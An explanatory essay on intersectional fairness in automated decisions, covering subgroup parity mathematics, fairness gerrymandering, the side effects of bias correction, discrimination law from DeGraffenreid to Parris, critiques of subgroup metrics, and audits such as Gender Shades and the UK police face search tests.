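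A tester who also checked for statistical significance might still notice a problem, because chance alone would produce a racial gap this large only about 2% of the time. But the tester would likely conclude that the system disadvantages non-white applicants in general, even though non-white men do as well as white men. If each subgroup had half as many applicants and the same rates, neither the race gap nor the sex gap would be significant at the usual 5% level, but the gap between non-white women and everyone else still would be.

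### Equality across subgroups is the stronger condition

A lender with the same selection rate for all four subgroups cannot fail a test on race or on sex. The rate for women, for example, is

P(D = 1 | woman) = Σ P(R = r | woman) × P(D = 1 | woman, R = r)

where D = 1 means approval, R is race and the sum runs over the races. The first factor is the share of women who belong to each race, and these shares add up to 1. If every subgroup's rate is 48%, their weighted average is 48% too, whatever the shares. Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, state the general rule: equality across all combinations of any number of attributes guarantees equality on each attribute, and on every smaller combination of them. The converse is false, as the lender with perfect parity on race and sex shows.

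The same reasoning applies when a test allows small differences, because an average lies between the lowest and highest values in it. If no two subgroups differ by more than five points, men and women cannot differ by more than that either. If the least selected subgroup has an impact ratio of at least 0.8, so does every group defined by race or sex alone.

However, all four rates have to match, not just those of women and men of the same race. The lender could approve 60% of white applicants and 40% of non-white applicants, whatever their sex. If 80% of the men but only 50% of the women were white, it would then approve 56% of men and 50% of women. Berkeley's overall gap arose in a similar way, with departments in place of races.

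### Error rates

A criterion that takes outcomes into account can miss the same failure just as easily, because each error rate is a selection rate within part of the data, either the people who would repay or those who would not. We can therefore use the numbers from the exact-parity example for the reliable applicants alone. Suppose the lender also has 1,000 unreliable applicants with the same mix of race and sex, and wrongly approves 20% of each subgroup.

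| | White men | White women | Non-white men | Non-white women | Men, women, white people and non-white people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 45% | 55% | 70% | 30% | 50% each |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% each |
| Share of approvals that are correct | 69% | 73% | 78% | 60% | 71% each |
| Selection rate | 32.5% | 37.5% | 45% | 25% | 35% each |

This lender exactly meets statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity on both race and sex. The theorems about conflicting criteria don't rule this out, because half of the people in every group would repay. Yet a non-white woman who would repay has a 30% chance of getting a loan, while a non-white man who would repay has a 70% chance. Adding more criteria to a single-attribute test does not solve the problem if every criterion still compares only white people with non-white people and men with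 women.

If any of these rates is equal across all the subgroups, it is still equal across race and across sex, but the weights used to average the subgroups depend on the rate. The true positive rate for women weights white and non-white women by how many of each would repay, while the share of approvals that are correct weights them by how many of each the lender approved.

### Fairness gerrymandering

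*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) names this failure after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. In fairness gerrymandering, a classifier passes a fairness test on each attribute separately but fails it badly on subgroups that combine them. The paper's example is a population with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women, in which a classifier accepts all the black men and white women and nobody else. It accepts half of each race and half of each sex, but no black women. If the true outcomes are unrelated to race and sex, its error rates are also equal across races and across sexes.

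Kearns and colleagues call this failure "fairness gerrymandering," though they write that it can be inadvertent. When a developer trains a model to be as accurate as possible, subject to parity on race and on sex, the training objective doesn't penalize large gaps between subgroups. If the most accurate model that meets both conditions treats non-white women badly, training will tend to produce that model.

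In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested how often this happens in real data. They trained models on four datasets, covering law students' bar exam results, adults' incomes, students' grades and violent crime in American communities. They equalized false positive rates on each protected attribute separately, then searched for subgroups with unusual rates. On three of the four datasets, these models were much less fair to subgroups than models trained for subgroup fairness directly. The exception was the law school data, where models that were fair on each attribute needed almost nothing more to be fair to subgroups. Having few protected attributes doesn't explain the exception, because the income data had even fewer and still showed a large difference.

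On every dataset except the students' grades, reducing the gaps on single attributes also reduced the gaps between subgroups, though by less than correcting the subgroups directly did. The search covered much more complicated subgroups than combinations of race and sex, so the study does not show how often non-white women lose out. It does show that the problem can arise when nobody is trying to cheat. Yet Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) report in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* that recent bias audits mostly ignore intersections.

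### When single-attribute results are enough

Perfect parity on race and sex, with the group sizes in the first example, is compatible with any approval rate for non-white women from 0% to 100%. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, asked what else a tester would need to know to work out the subgroup results. Their answer involves two assumptions about independence. For approvals, these are:

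- Race and sex are independent among applicants, so the share of women is the same in every race.
- Race and sex are also independent among the people the lender approves.

To see why these are sufficient, start from Bayes' rule, which gives a subgroup's approval rate as

P(D = 1 | race, sex) = P(D = 1) × P(race, sex | D = 1) / P(race, sex)

If both assumptions hold, the numerator and the denominator of the fraction each split into one factor for race and one for sex. A subgroup's rate is then the overall rate multiplied by an adjustment for race and an adjustment for sex, and so

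lowest subgroup impact ratio = impact ratio for race × impact ratio for sex

A lender that approves 50% of white men, 45% of white women, 40% of non-white men and 36% of non-white women meets both assumptions, given the group sizes above. Its impact ratios are 0.90 for sex and 0.80 for race, so the ratio for non-white women is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. Even in this ideal case, a system can pass both tests, with ratios of at least 0.8, and still fail non-white women, though their ratio cannot fall below 0.64. With a third attribute, that minimum drops to 0.51.

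The assumption about approved applicants is the difficult one. In both of the main examples, race and sex are independent among applicants, because half of the applicants of each race are women. But in the exact-parity example, they are not independent among approved applicants, because women are 55% of the approved white applicants and 30% of the approved non-white applicants. Multiplying the two single-attribute ratios would give non-white women a ratio of 1.00, but their true ratio is 0.43. Molina and Loiseau give a similar counterexample with four subgroups of equal size. Two have a rate of 75% and two have a rate of 25%, so every single-attribute rate is 50%, but the lowest subgroup ratio is one third.

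Molina and Loiseau admit that real data almost never meet their conditions by chance. Their exact result covers gaps in refusals as well as approvals, so it also requires race and sex to be independent among the people refused. With a yes-or-no decision, all three conditions can hold only if at least one of race and sex makes no difference to approval. The result has little practical use for two attributes, because a tester who can check how race and sex combine among approved applicants already has the numbers needed to calculate each subgroup's rate.

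For data that don't meet the conditions, Molina and Loiseau prove a bound. They measure a disparity by the logarithm of the ratio between two rates, which turns the multiplication above into addition. The bound is

ε = 2√2 × s / √δ + u

where u is the sum of the single-attribute disparities (for approvals or for refusals, whichever is larger) and s measures how far the data depart from independence. If race and sex are independent among all applicants, among those approved and among those refused, s is zero. The bound is about random comparisons: pick a decision, then pick two people who received it, and compare how often their subgroups receive it. In all but a share δ of these comparisons, the disparity is at most ε.

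For the lender that approves 32% of non-white women, s is about 0.073 and u is about 0.27. With δ set at 10%, ε is 0.93, so the bound guarantees a ratio of at least 0.39 in 90% of comparisons, although the true ratio is never below 0.64. Extending the guarantee to 99% of comparisons lowers the guaranteed ratio to about 0.10. Most of a small minority could also fall within the share that the bound leaves out, and averages are most likely to hide small minorities.

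Estimating subgroup disparities from single-attribute disparities is more useful when there are many attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 subgroups, and a dataset may contain nobody from some of them, so a tester cannot calculate every rate. Molina and Loiseau tested their methods on 1990 US census data with eight protected attributes. Adding up the single-attribute disparities gave a reasonable approximation of the worst subgroup disparity, and combining some of the attributes into one before adding improved it. Their bounds were loose, however, and on artificial data with randomly generated disparities, the simple sum was close to zero and useless as an approximation.

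### Correcting one attribute can move the harm

A developer who finds a gap on one attribute will usually try to close it, and the correction can make things worse for another group. The lender that approves 46.4% of women and 50% of men could reach exact parity on sex by approving 18 more women. The sex test does not require any of them to be non-white. If all 18 are white, the rate for white women rises to 54.5%, and the impact ratio for non-white people falls from 0.82 to 0.78, so the lender now fails on race. The ratio for non-white women falls from 0.64 to 0.59. They lose no loans in this example, but they could lose places if a university with a fixed number of places made the same correction.

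*Quota-based debiasing can decrease representation of already underrepresented groups* (2020) describes a more direct harm, which it calls the debiasing paradox. When a group is ahead on average but contains the worst-off subgroup, a correction that holds back the whole group also holds back that subgroup. In the paper's everyday example, part of the pay gap between women and men may come from a penalty for looking after children, so a correction based only on sex could have unintended effects on men who look after children and on women who don't.

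*Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), the largest comparison of such side effects described here, applied 11 correction methods to five datasets, each with two protected attributes. Correcting for one attribute increased unfairness on the other in 57.5% of scenarios on average, and in up to 88.3%. A correction with no systematic side effect might make the other attribute slightly worse about half the time, so the average is less alarming than it sounds. The increase was both large and statistically significant in 29.1% of scenarios on average, which is a more informative figure.

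The size of the side effect depends on the method. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025), a later comparison, found that several newer methods worsened bias on the other attribute by no more than 5%. The size also depends on how the attributes are related, according to research reviewed in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026). Some side effects are beneficial. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) examined attempts to reduce one kind of bias in language models and found that, among the side effects on other kinds, religious bias showed both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations.

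Correcting for one attribute and then the other is unreliable because the second correction can undo the first. One common method balances the groups by giving some training examples more weight than others. Chen and colleagues point out that changing the weights to balance race can disrupt the earlier weighting that balanced sex. They therefore recommend handling both attributes at once.

The choice of categories also matters. Lee and colleagues corrected predictions of reoffending in the COMPAS data using only two ethnic categories, Caucasian and non-Caucasian. The gap between these categories shrank, but gaps remained between men and women and among the ethnic groups combined as non-Caucasian. When they included sex and the full list of ethnic groups in the correction, the predicted rates became similar across the subgroups too, but the predictions lost some accuracy.

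Correcting for both attributes together still leaves some people worse off. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested seven methods on 12 tasks, each with four subgroups defined by two attributes. The methods generally raised selection rates for the two least privileged subgroups and lowered them for the most privileged one. True and false positive rates changed in the same way, so the subgroups that received more correct approvals also received more mistaken ones. A mistaken loan approval may not help an applicant who cannot repay.

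## What makes a disadvantage intersectional

Discrimination can affect people with a combination of attributes without showing up when each attribute is examined separately. American courts faced this problem decades before computer scientists named it fairness gerrymandering. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employment discrimination, lists race and sex as separate grounds. Judges had to decide whether a Black woman could sue over her treatment as a Black woman, or had to prove discrimination against either Black people or women in general.

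### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

Until May 1970, General Motors (GM) kept women off most of the assembly line at its St. Louis car plant. Missouri law limited women to nine hours' work a day, and GM employed them only where they could leave after nine hours without disrupting production. The cushion room, which made seats and upholstery, was one such place, but no Black women worked there. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the plant's only Black female employee before 1970 was a janitor. GM hired 6 Black women for production jobs in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. By late 1973 the plant employed 155 Black women, less than 2% of its workers.

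In January 1974, during a recession, GM cut the workforce at one plant from 8,561 to 6,378. Its union agreement required it to lay off the newest workers first, and the cuts reached people hired after 24 May 1968. About a quarter of the plant's workers lost their jobs, including every Black woman except one janitor. Five of these women sued, arguing that the seniority rule, which made no mention of race or sex, prolonged the effects of GM's earlier discrimination against Black women.

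In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri considered sex and race one at a time. It rejected the sex claim partly because GM had hired women for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It accepted that the women had stated a race claim, but dismissed it and suggested that they join another race discrimination case against GM. The judge in that other case refused to combine the two cases.

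The district court declined to consider race and sex together because it had found no earlier decision that treated Black women as a protected class, and no sign that Congress had wanted them to be one. It also thought a combined claim would be a "super-remedy" that gave Black women greater standing than Black men, and feared that the number of protected classes would grow by "the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". The appeals court did not fully accept this reasoning. After two new Supreme Court rulings, it upheld part of the decision on other grounds and reversed the rest.

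In DeGraffenreid, the district court did not compare hiring rates. It treated the presence of some women at GM as evidence that the seniority rule did not perpetuate sex discrimination, so the hiring of white women counted against a claim by Black women. The case is not a clean example of a system that passes a test on sex but fails Black women, because GM had excluded women of every race from most production jobs.

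### Crenshaw's argument

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in an article that begins with this case. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, argues roughly as follows:

1. The law treats discrimination as the use of race or sex to distort a decision that would otherwise be fair. A plaintiff must therefore show that she would have done better but for her race, or but for her sex.
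2. This is easiest for people with only one disadvantage. White women therefore provide the standard case of sex discrimination, and Black men the standard case of race discrimination.
3. Black women's experience sometimes resembles that of white women or Black men, but sometimes differs from both.
4. The law therefore protects Black women only as far as their experience matches that of one of the other two groups.

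She adds that feminist and anti-racist politics have often made the same mistake, and that including Black women in an unchanged framework would not correct it.

She supports the second step with how courts handled three cases. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, a Black woman challenged her employer's record on promotions. The court would not let her represent all the women at the company, because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman and might not represent white women adequately. She could then use only statistics about Black women, who were so few that promoting two of them to supervisor would have brought their number up to the expected level. The court did not consider this shortfall enough to show a disparity. In *Payne v. Travenol*, the court did not let Black women represent Black men. It found extensive racial discrimination at the plant, yet the men received no share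 of the remedy.

Crenshaw argues that Black women may suffer the same discrimination as white women or as Black men, the combined effects of both, or discrimination aimed at them as Black women. She compares discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, which can come from more than one direction. She criticises one court for treating Black women as the same as white women, and two others for treating them as too different to represent anyone else. These criticisms are consistent unless all Black women's claims must be of one kind.

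Crenshaw also points out an inconsistency in the courts' treatment of white men. A white man who complains that an employer favours minorities and women is also combining claims of race and sex discrimination, since white women do not share his complaint about race and Black men do not share his complaint about sex. She found no court that had rejected such a case for combining them.

Three cases can't show how courts behaved in general, and Crenshaw acknowledges that some had ruled the other way. But her argument about the "but for" test doesn't depend on how common the mistake was. If an employer mistreats only Black women, Black men and white women will both do well, and their success will look like evidence that neither race nor sex played a part.

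### Later rulings on combined claims

Dafro Jefferies, a Black woman, worked for a non-profit agency in Houston and applied several times for promotion. Men or non-Black women got every job she applied for. When she applied for one of two vacancies in 1974, she found that a Black man already had the post. The trial court found no race discrimination, because the man was Black, and no sex discrimination, partly because women held 16 of the agency's 36 supervisory jobs.

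In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that the trial court should also have considered race and sex together. Title VII forbids discrimination because of "race, color, religion, sex, or national origin", and the judges took "or" to cover any combination of these. They noted that the House of Representatives had refused to add "solely" before "sex". They also relied on rulings that an employer may not refuse women with young children while hiring men with young children. They reasoned that it would be illogical to protect mothers as a subgroup of women but not Black women, since Title VII also forbids racial discrimination. The employer's treatment of Black men and white women was therefore irrelevant to whether it had discriminated against Black women. The judges sent the claim back to the trial court for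 further findings.

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a narrower view in *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016). David Parris, a retired academic, wanted his male partner to receive a survivor's pension. Howard (2024) recounts in *Intersectional discrimination and EU law* that the couple had been together for more than 30 years and entered a civil partnership in Britain in 2009, when Parris was 63. The college's scheme paid a survivor's pension only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. Ireland did not recognise civil partnerships until 2011, so gay members who turned 60 before then could not legally meet the condition, as the law firm William Fry explains.

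The court found no discrimination by sexual orientation, because the age limit also applied to heterosexual couples. It found no unlawful age discrimination either, because EU law lets pension schemes set age limits. It then held that the two grounds combined could not amount to discrimination if neither did separately. The court's adviser, Advocate General Juliane Kokott, had concluded the opposite and warned that the judgment would reflect real life only if the court analysed the two factors together.

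Howard wants the court to reconsider. A 2023 EU directive on equal pay defines intersectional discrimination as discrimination based on sex combined with another protected ground. That definition would not have helped Parris, whose claim concerned age and sexual orientation, but it weakens the idea that EU law does not allow combined claims.

### Four types of discrimination

Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, turned these legal ideas into formulas. They begin with the ordinary gaps on each attribute:

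Δ(sex) = P(D = 1 | woman) − P(D = 1 | man)

Δ(race) = P(D = 1 | non-white) − P(D = 1 | white)

They then define the interaction, which is the part of a subgroup's result that the separate effects of race and sex do not account for:

Δ(sex × race) = P(D = 1 | non-white woman) − P(D = 1 | non-white man) − P(D = 1 | white woman) + P(D = 1 | white man)

This compares the gap between women and men among non-white people with the same gap among white people. If the two gaps are equal, the interaction is zero. The table gives an example of each type for a lender with four subgroups of equal size.

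| Type | Which quantities are not zero | White men | White women | Non-white men | Non-white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-axis | One of the two gaps | 50% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Multiple (additive) | Both gaps | 50% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Intersectional | Only the interaction | 40% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Compounded | Both gaps and the interaction | 50% | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The lender in the exact-parity example approved 45% of white men, 55% of white women, 70% of non-white men and 30% of non-white women. Its approvals have an interaction of −50 percentage points and no gap on race or on sex, so the disadvantage is purely intersectional by this definition.

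The definition excludes cases that most people would consider the clearest. One is the earlier lender that approved 32% of non-white women and 50% of everyone else. Its average approval rates for women and for non-white people were also lower, so its discrimination counts as compounded. Parris's case is similar. If each group of pension scheme members gets a 1 when it could have met the condition and a 0 when it could not, older gay members get 0, while younger gay members and heterosexual members of any age get 1. The interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, but the averages for older members and for gay members are also lower. Kanubala and Valera call the case a clear example of intersectional discrimination, though it doesn't fit their formula for it.

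The gaps can also mislead when race and sex are correlated. The lender that approved 60% of white and 40% of non-white applicants, whatever their sex, still had a gap between men and women because a larger share of the men were white. Under the formulas, this would count as multiple discrimination, although sex played no part in the decisions. Comparing women with men of the same race, and non-white people with white people of the same sex, instead of comparing overall averages, would avoid both problems.

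### Why additivity depends on the scale

Whether a disadvantage is more than the sum of its parts also depends on how one adds the parts. In the example of multiple discrimination, the rates are 50% for white men, 40% for white women, 40% for non-white men and 30% for non-white women. The twenty-point gap between non-white women and white men equals the ten-point gap for white women plus the ten-point gap for non-white men, so there is no interaction when the gaps are measured in percentage points.

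The four-fifths rule, however, uses ratios. White women and non-white men are each approved at 0.8 times the rate of white men. If these effects multiply, non-white women should have an approval rate of 50% × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32%. Their actual rate is 30%, so they are slightly worse off than the separate effects predict. If we use ratios of refusal rates instead, they are slightly better off than predicted.

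| Method | White men | White women | Non-white men | Non-white women if there were no interaction | Non-white women's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in approval rates | 50% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Ratios of approval rates | 50% | 40% | 40% | 32% | 30% |
| Ratios of refusal rates | 50% | 60% | 60% | 72% | 70% |

The same loan decisions can show no interaction, an interaction against non-white women, or one in their favour, depending on the scale used to measure it. No scale is correct in general. A researcher who reports that a system's bias is or is not intersectional should therefore say which scale she used, especially if the interaction is small.

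The choice of scale doesn't matter when neither attribute has an effect without the other. If white men, white women and non-white men all have a rate of 50%, every method predicts 50% for non-white women too, so an actual rate of 32% would show an interaction on any scale. An employer that mistreats only Black women, as Jefferies alleged, would produce this pattern. Cases are ambiguous when white women and non-white men are also worse off than white men.

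### An experiment on subgroup metrics

Researchers have proposed many metrics that compare intersectional subgroups. Kanubala and Valera wanted to know whether these metrics detect interaction between attributes or only the size of the gaps between subgroups. This is hard to test on real data because nobody knows where the bias came from, so they generated five artificial datasets of 10,000 loan applicants each. Every applicant had a sex, race, education, income and savings. Three coefficients determined how strongly sex, race and their combination affected the decision.

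| Dataset | Sex | Race | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single-axis | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiple | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Intersectional | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Compounded | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 |

Kanubala and Valera applied four metrics to the decisions. All four were close to zero when there was no bias, and they increased in order from single-axis to intersectional, multiple and compounded bias. All four also rose when the researchers gradually strengthened the interaction alone. But the metrics rose when only the separate effects of race and sex grew stronger too, so a high score did not show which type of bias was present. Kanubala and Valera conclude that the metrics are more sensitive to additive discrimination than to the kind that intersectionality theory emphasises, and that audits based on them may underestimate harm.

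The experiment supports the finding that the metrics cannot distinguish the types of bias. It gives much weaker support for the claim that they are more sensitive to additive bias, because nothing indicates that the datasets had gaps of the same size. Suppose two lenders each have four subgroups of applicants, all of equal size. One lender approves 50%, 40%, 40% and 30% of the applicants in each subgroup, which is purely additive, and the other approves 50%, 50%, 50% and 30%. In both cases, the worst-treated subgroup's approval rate is 0.6 times that of the best-treated one. Both lenders would score the same on the two metrics that compare subgroups with one another. The second lender would score worse on the other two, which compare each subgroup with the overall average (40% for the first lender and 45% for the second). So when the largest gap is the same, none of the four metrics is more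 sensitive to additive bias in this example.

The "intersectional" dataset changes the treatment of only one subgroup. That probably creates gaps by race and by sex as well, so the dataset would count as compounded under the paper's own definition. The coefficients act on the threshold for a favourable decision, not directly on the approval rate, so effects that add up exactly on one scale may not add up on the other.

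### Whether a test has to identify the type

Some people would reply to Kanubala and Valera that a fairness test should find the worst-treated group, whether or not its disadvantage is additive. A non-white woman with a 30% chance of a loan is no better off if statisticians can split her disadvantage into a part for race and a part for sex. A test for interaction alone would pass the lender with approval rates of 50%, 40%, 40% and 30%, even though the impact ratio for non-white women is 0.6.

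Crenshaw's article partly supports this reply. She writes that the intersectional experience is greater than the sum of racism and sexism, and Kanubala and Valera build on that idea. But she also includes the combined effects of separate race and sex discrimination among the harms that courts overlook. She says courts that insist on knowing whether race or sex caused an injury are like someone who won't call an ambulance until the driver responsible is identified.

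It is often impossible to tell whether discrimination is additive or intersectional. Howard describes German research in which women with Turkish names were less likely to get a job interview than women with German names and identical CVs, and less likely still if they also wore a headscarf. Kanubala and Valera treat this as intersectional discrimination, while Howard thinks one could call it either additive or intersectional. The three interview rates are not enough to decide, because the formula also requires the rate for women with German names who wear headscarves. Howard argues that if the law clearly allowed claims on combined grounds, nobody would need to make the distinction.

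The distinction is still useful for choosing a remedy. The lender with rates of 50%, 40%, 40% and 30% could equalize them by adding ten points for all women and ten points for all non-white applicants. This approach would fail for the lender with rates of 50%, 50%, 50% and 30%, because any increase for all women would put white women ahead, and any increase for all non-white applicants would put non-white men ahead. This lender has to examine what happens to non-white women in particular. Kanubala and Valera recommend causal methods for separating the effects, although Kohler-Hausmann's objections to treating race as a cause in counterfactual tests would apply to these methods too. It therefore makes sense to look for the worst-treated subgroup first and investigate the type of bias afterwards.

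### Kong's critique of subgroup parity

A more fundamental criticism is that comparing subgroups, by any formula, leaves out most of what intersectionality means. *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (Kong, 2022) makes this criticism of the usual definition in computer science, under which an algorithm is intersectionally fair if some statistic is roughly equal across all combinations of the protected attributes.

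Kong argues that this definition focuses on attributes, such as race and sex, when the theory is mainly about systems of oppression, such as racism and sexism. She cites Crenshaw's later work on domestic violence. Services designed around white middle-class women often failed women of colour, who might also face poverty, a lack of child care, racial bias in employment and no help in their own language. Dividing the women into finer categories would not by itself show how these obstacles combined to keep them in abusive homes.

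Kong makes the same point about face recognition programs that perform worst on Black women. The immediate cause may be a shortage of Black women's faces in the training photographs. She suggests that this shortage may reflect the assumptions of the workers who collect the pictures, their low pay and weak position, and the lack of Black women among the engineers who might have noticed it. Her account of the workers' assumptions is a plausible hypothesis rather than a finding. But if she is right, a company that equalised one program's error rates would leave the underlying conditions in place, and its next program might well have the same problem.

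Kong also denies that equal rates are always fair. Suppose 30 white men and three Black women apply to a graduate programme in philosophy. Admitting a third of each group would bring in ten white men and one Black woman, and would reproduce the existing imbalance in a field where Black people earned only 1.1% of American doctorates, according to a 2018 survey. Kong thinks it may be fairer to admit two or all three of the Black women. Many people would disagree with her about which standard to apply, but the same dispute would arise if the programme compared only Black and white applicants. Her objection is therefore to statistical parity in general rather than to dividing people into subgroups.

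Kong's most distinctive argument is that testers face a dilemma about which subgroups to compare. Suppose a company's hiring program has learned from past employees that Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees tend to succeed, and that Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees do not. The tester must decide whether the second group should count as protected. If every combination of characteristics deserves a test, the groups shrink until they are individuals. Thirty yes-or-no attributes already produce more than a billion subgroups. But if the tester stops earlier, someone can always object that the stopping point is arbitrary and leaves a disadvantaged group unprotected, a problem Kong regards as fairness gerrymandering again.

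The district court in DeGraffenreid had feared the same multiplication of groups and refused to recognize even one combination for that reason. But a court can hear a claim from Black women without agreeing to hear one from every possible group, and the GM workers' claim concerned a single group with an obvious history of exclusion.

### Which groups deserve a test

One way to limit the list is to use only the attributes that the law protects. This gives testers a clear rule, but Kong objects that the law changes slowly. Legal protection against discrimination by sexual orientation or gender identity is fairly recent, and people suffered such discrimination before then. The legal list is a reasonable minimum for a test, but a group left off it may still have a valid complaint.

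Testers can also choose subgroups large enough to measure, as Kearns and colleagues do. Kong objects that a group may be small in the data because of the discrimination it has suffered. GM's records for 1969, for example, would have contained one Black woman. Kong's objection rules out treating a group's size as a measure of its importance. But testers still can't estimate an approval rate reliably from three applicants, so they need other evidence about small groups, such as complaints, interviews or a review of individual decisions.

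Some groups do not appear in the data. Kong describes what happened to Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary design scholar, at airport security. The officer running the body scanner had to press a button for "male" or "female", and the machine was likely to flag Costanza-Chock's body as suspicious either way. A tester could not compare false alarm rates for nonbinary passengers, because the system had no category for them.

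Testers could instead choose groups by social history, giving priority to those that have faced lasting and well-documented oppression. This fits Kong's emphasis on structures and distinguishes between her examples, since Asian women in American companies have a history of discrimination by race and sex, while Asian American men with West Coast degrees have no comparable history. But history is an incomplete guide to what an automated system will do. A list of historically oppressed groups would not have led testers of the Toronto school boards' online classes to check pupils whose surnames began with Z. The relevant history also differs between countries, and people disagree about it. History is more useful for deciding which groups to test first than for ruling any out.

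Kong recommends that researchers consult the people a system affects, such as defendants, prisoners, advocates, social workers, police, judges and lawyers for a program that predicts reoffending. These discussions could reveal a missing category, as Costanza-Chock's account did, or a harm that no one had thought to record. But they would not remove the dilemma, because someone must still choose whom to invite, and very small groups may have no organisation to speak for them. Prisoners and police officers are also unlikely to agree about what matters. The main advantage of consultation is that people who were left out can see how the choice was made and challenge it.

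None of these methods produces a complete list of groups, but the dilemma is less damaging than Kong suggests. An incomplete choice of groups need not be arbitrary if the tester gives reasons for it and will add groups when new evidence appears. Testing the four combinations of race and sex is incomplete, but it improves on testing race and sex separately. Kong agrees that equalising outcomes across such subgroups is a step forward, though not enough to make an algorithm fair.

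Statistics can also help test a structural explanation. The Eighth Circuit reports that GM blamed the near absence of women from its production departments on state laws about working hours and moving machinery, and on its own height and weight requirements. These may explain why so few women worked on the assembly line before 1970, but not why the cushion room, where GM did employ women, had no Black women. Only a count by both race and sex would have shown that absence.

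## What tests of real systems have found at the intersections

Testing a system for bias by race and sex together requires data with enough people in each combination, which the standard collections of face photographs long lacked. In two widely used collections, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin. The computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru built their own collection to test three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and published the results in 2018 as *Gender Shades*.

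### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru gathered portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They compared skin types instead of races, because racial categories vary between countries. A dermatologist rated each face's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves. Microsoft's program made the following errors.

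| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker skin | 20.8% | 6.0% | 12.9% |
| Lighter skin | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Everyone | 10.7% | 2.6% | 6.3% |

Testing sex and skin type separately would have revealed a problem here, since both gaps are large. But it would have understated the error rate for darker-skinned women, which was about twice the average for women.

The program from Face++, a Chinese company, misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.7% of darker-skinned men, about the same as its 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Nearly all its errors on darker-skinned people were therefore on women, though the 16.5% average for the whole group suggests a general difficulty with dark skin.

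All three companies released new versions. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM, where it had been 34.7%. Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of the same group. The contrast suggests publicity had pushed the first three companies to act. But the second test reused the original photographs, so it is weaker evidence of how the systems perform on other faces. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and Microsoft began withdrawing its gender classifier in 2022.

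### The UK's police face search

Some systems try to identify a person rather than guess their gender, and a mistake can make the wrong person a suspect. British police search for faces in the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they run around 25,000 searches a month. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera or a doorbell, and Cognitec's software returns a list of similar faces.

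The software gives each comparison a similarity score. Police can set a threshold, and the software lists only the faces that score above it. With a lower threshold, the software finds more of the people the police are looking for but also lists more strangers.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured both effects. The Home Office commissioned the test from the laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, which used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the Police Cadets. The volunteers included 60 Black women, 51 Black men, 53 Asian women, 45 Asian men, 82 white women and 86 white men. The laboratory searched for their faces among about 180,000 real custody photographs, roughly 30,000 from each of these six groups.

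In 3,513 searches, the database also contained another picture of the volunteer. With no threshold, the software ranked that picture first in all but three of them. This near-perfect result is no guide to what happens when the person is absent from the database, because the software will then list only strangers. The laboratory therefore ran another 3,914 searches without the volunteer's own picture and calculated the false positive identification rate:

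FPIR = searches that return anyone above the threshold / all searches for people who are not in the database

A search that returns one stranger counts the same as a search that returns fifty. The test results are broken down by the race and sex of the person the police are looking for, though most of the strangers on the list share that person's race and sex.

### False matches by race and sex

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive identification rates were as follows.

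| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3.0% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Black | 9.9% | 0.4% | 5.5% |
| White | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.04% |
| Everyone | 3.8% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

A test on race alone would have detected a problem, since the rate for Black people, 5.5%, was far above the rate for white people. But it would have attributed the harm to Black people as a group, when it fell mainly on Black women. Their rate was nearly twice the 5.5% figure, while Black men's rate was well below the average for everyone and much closer to white men's than to Black women's.

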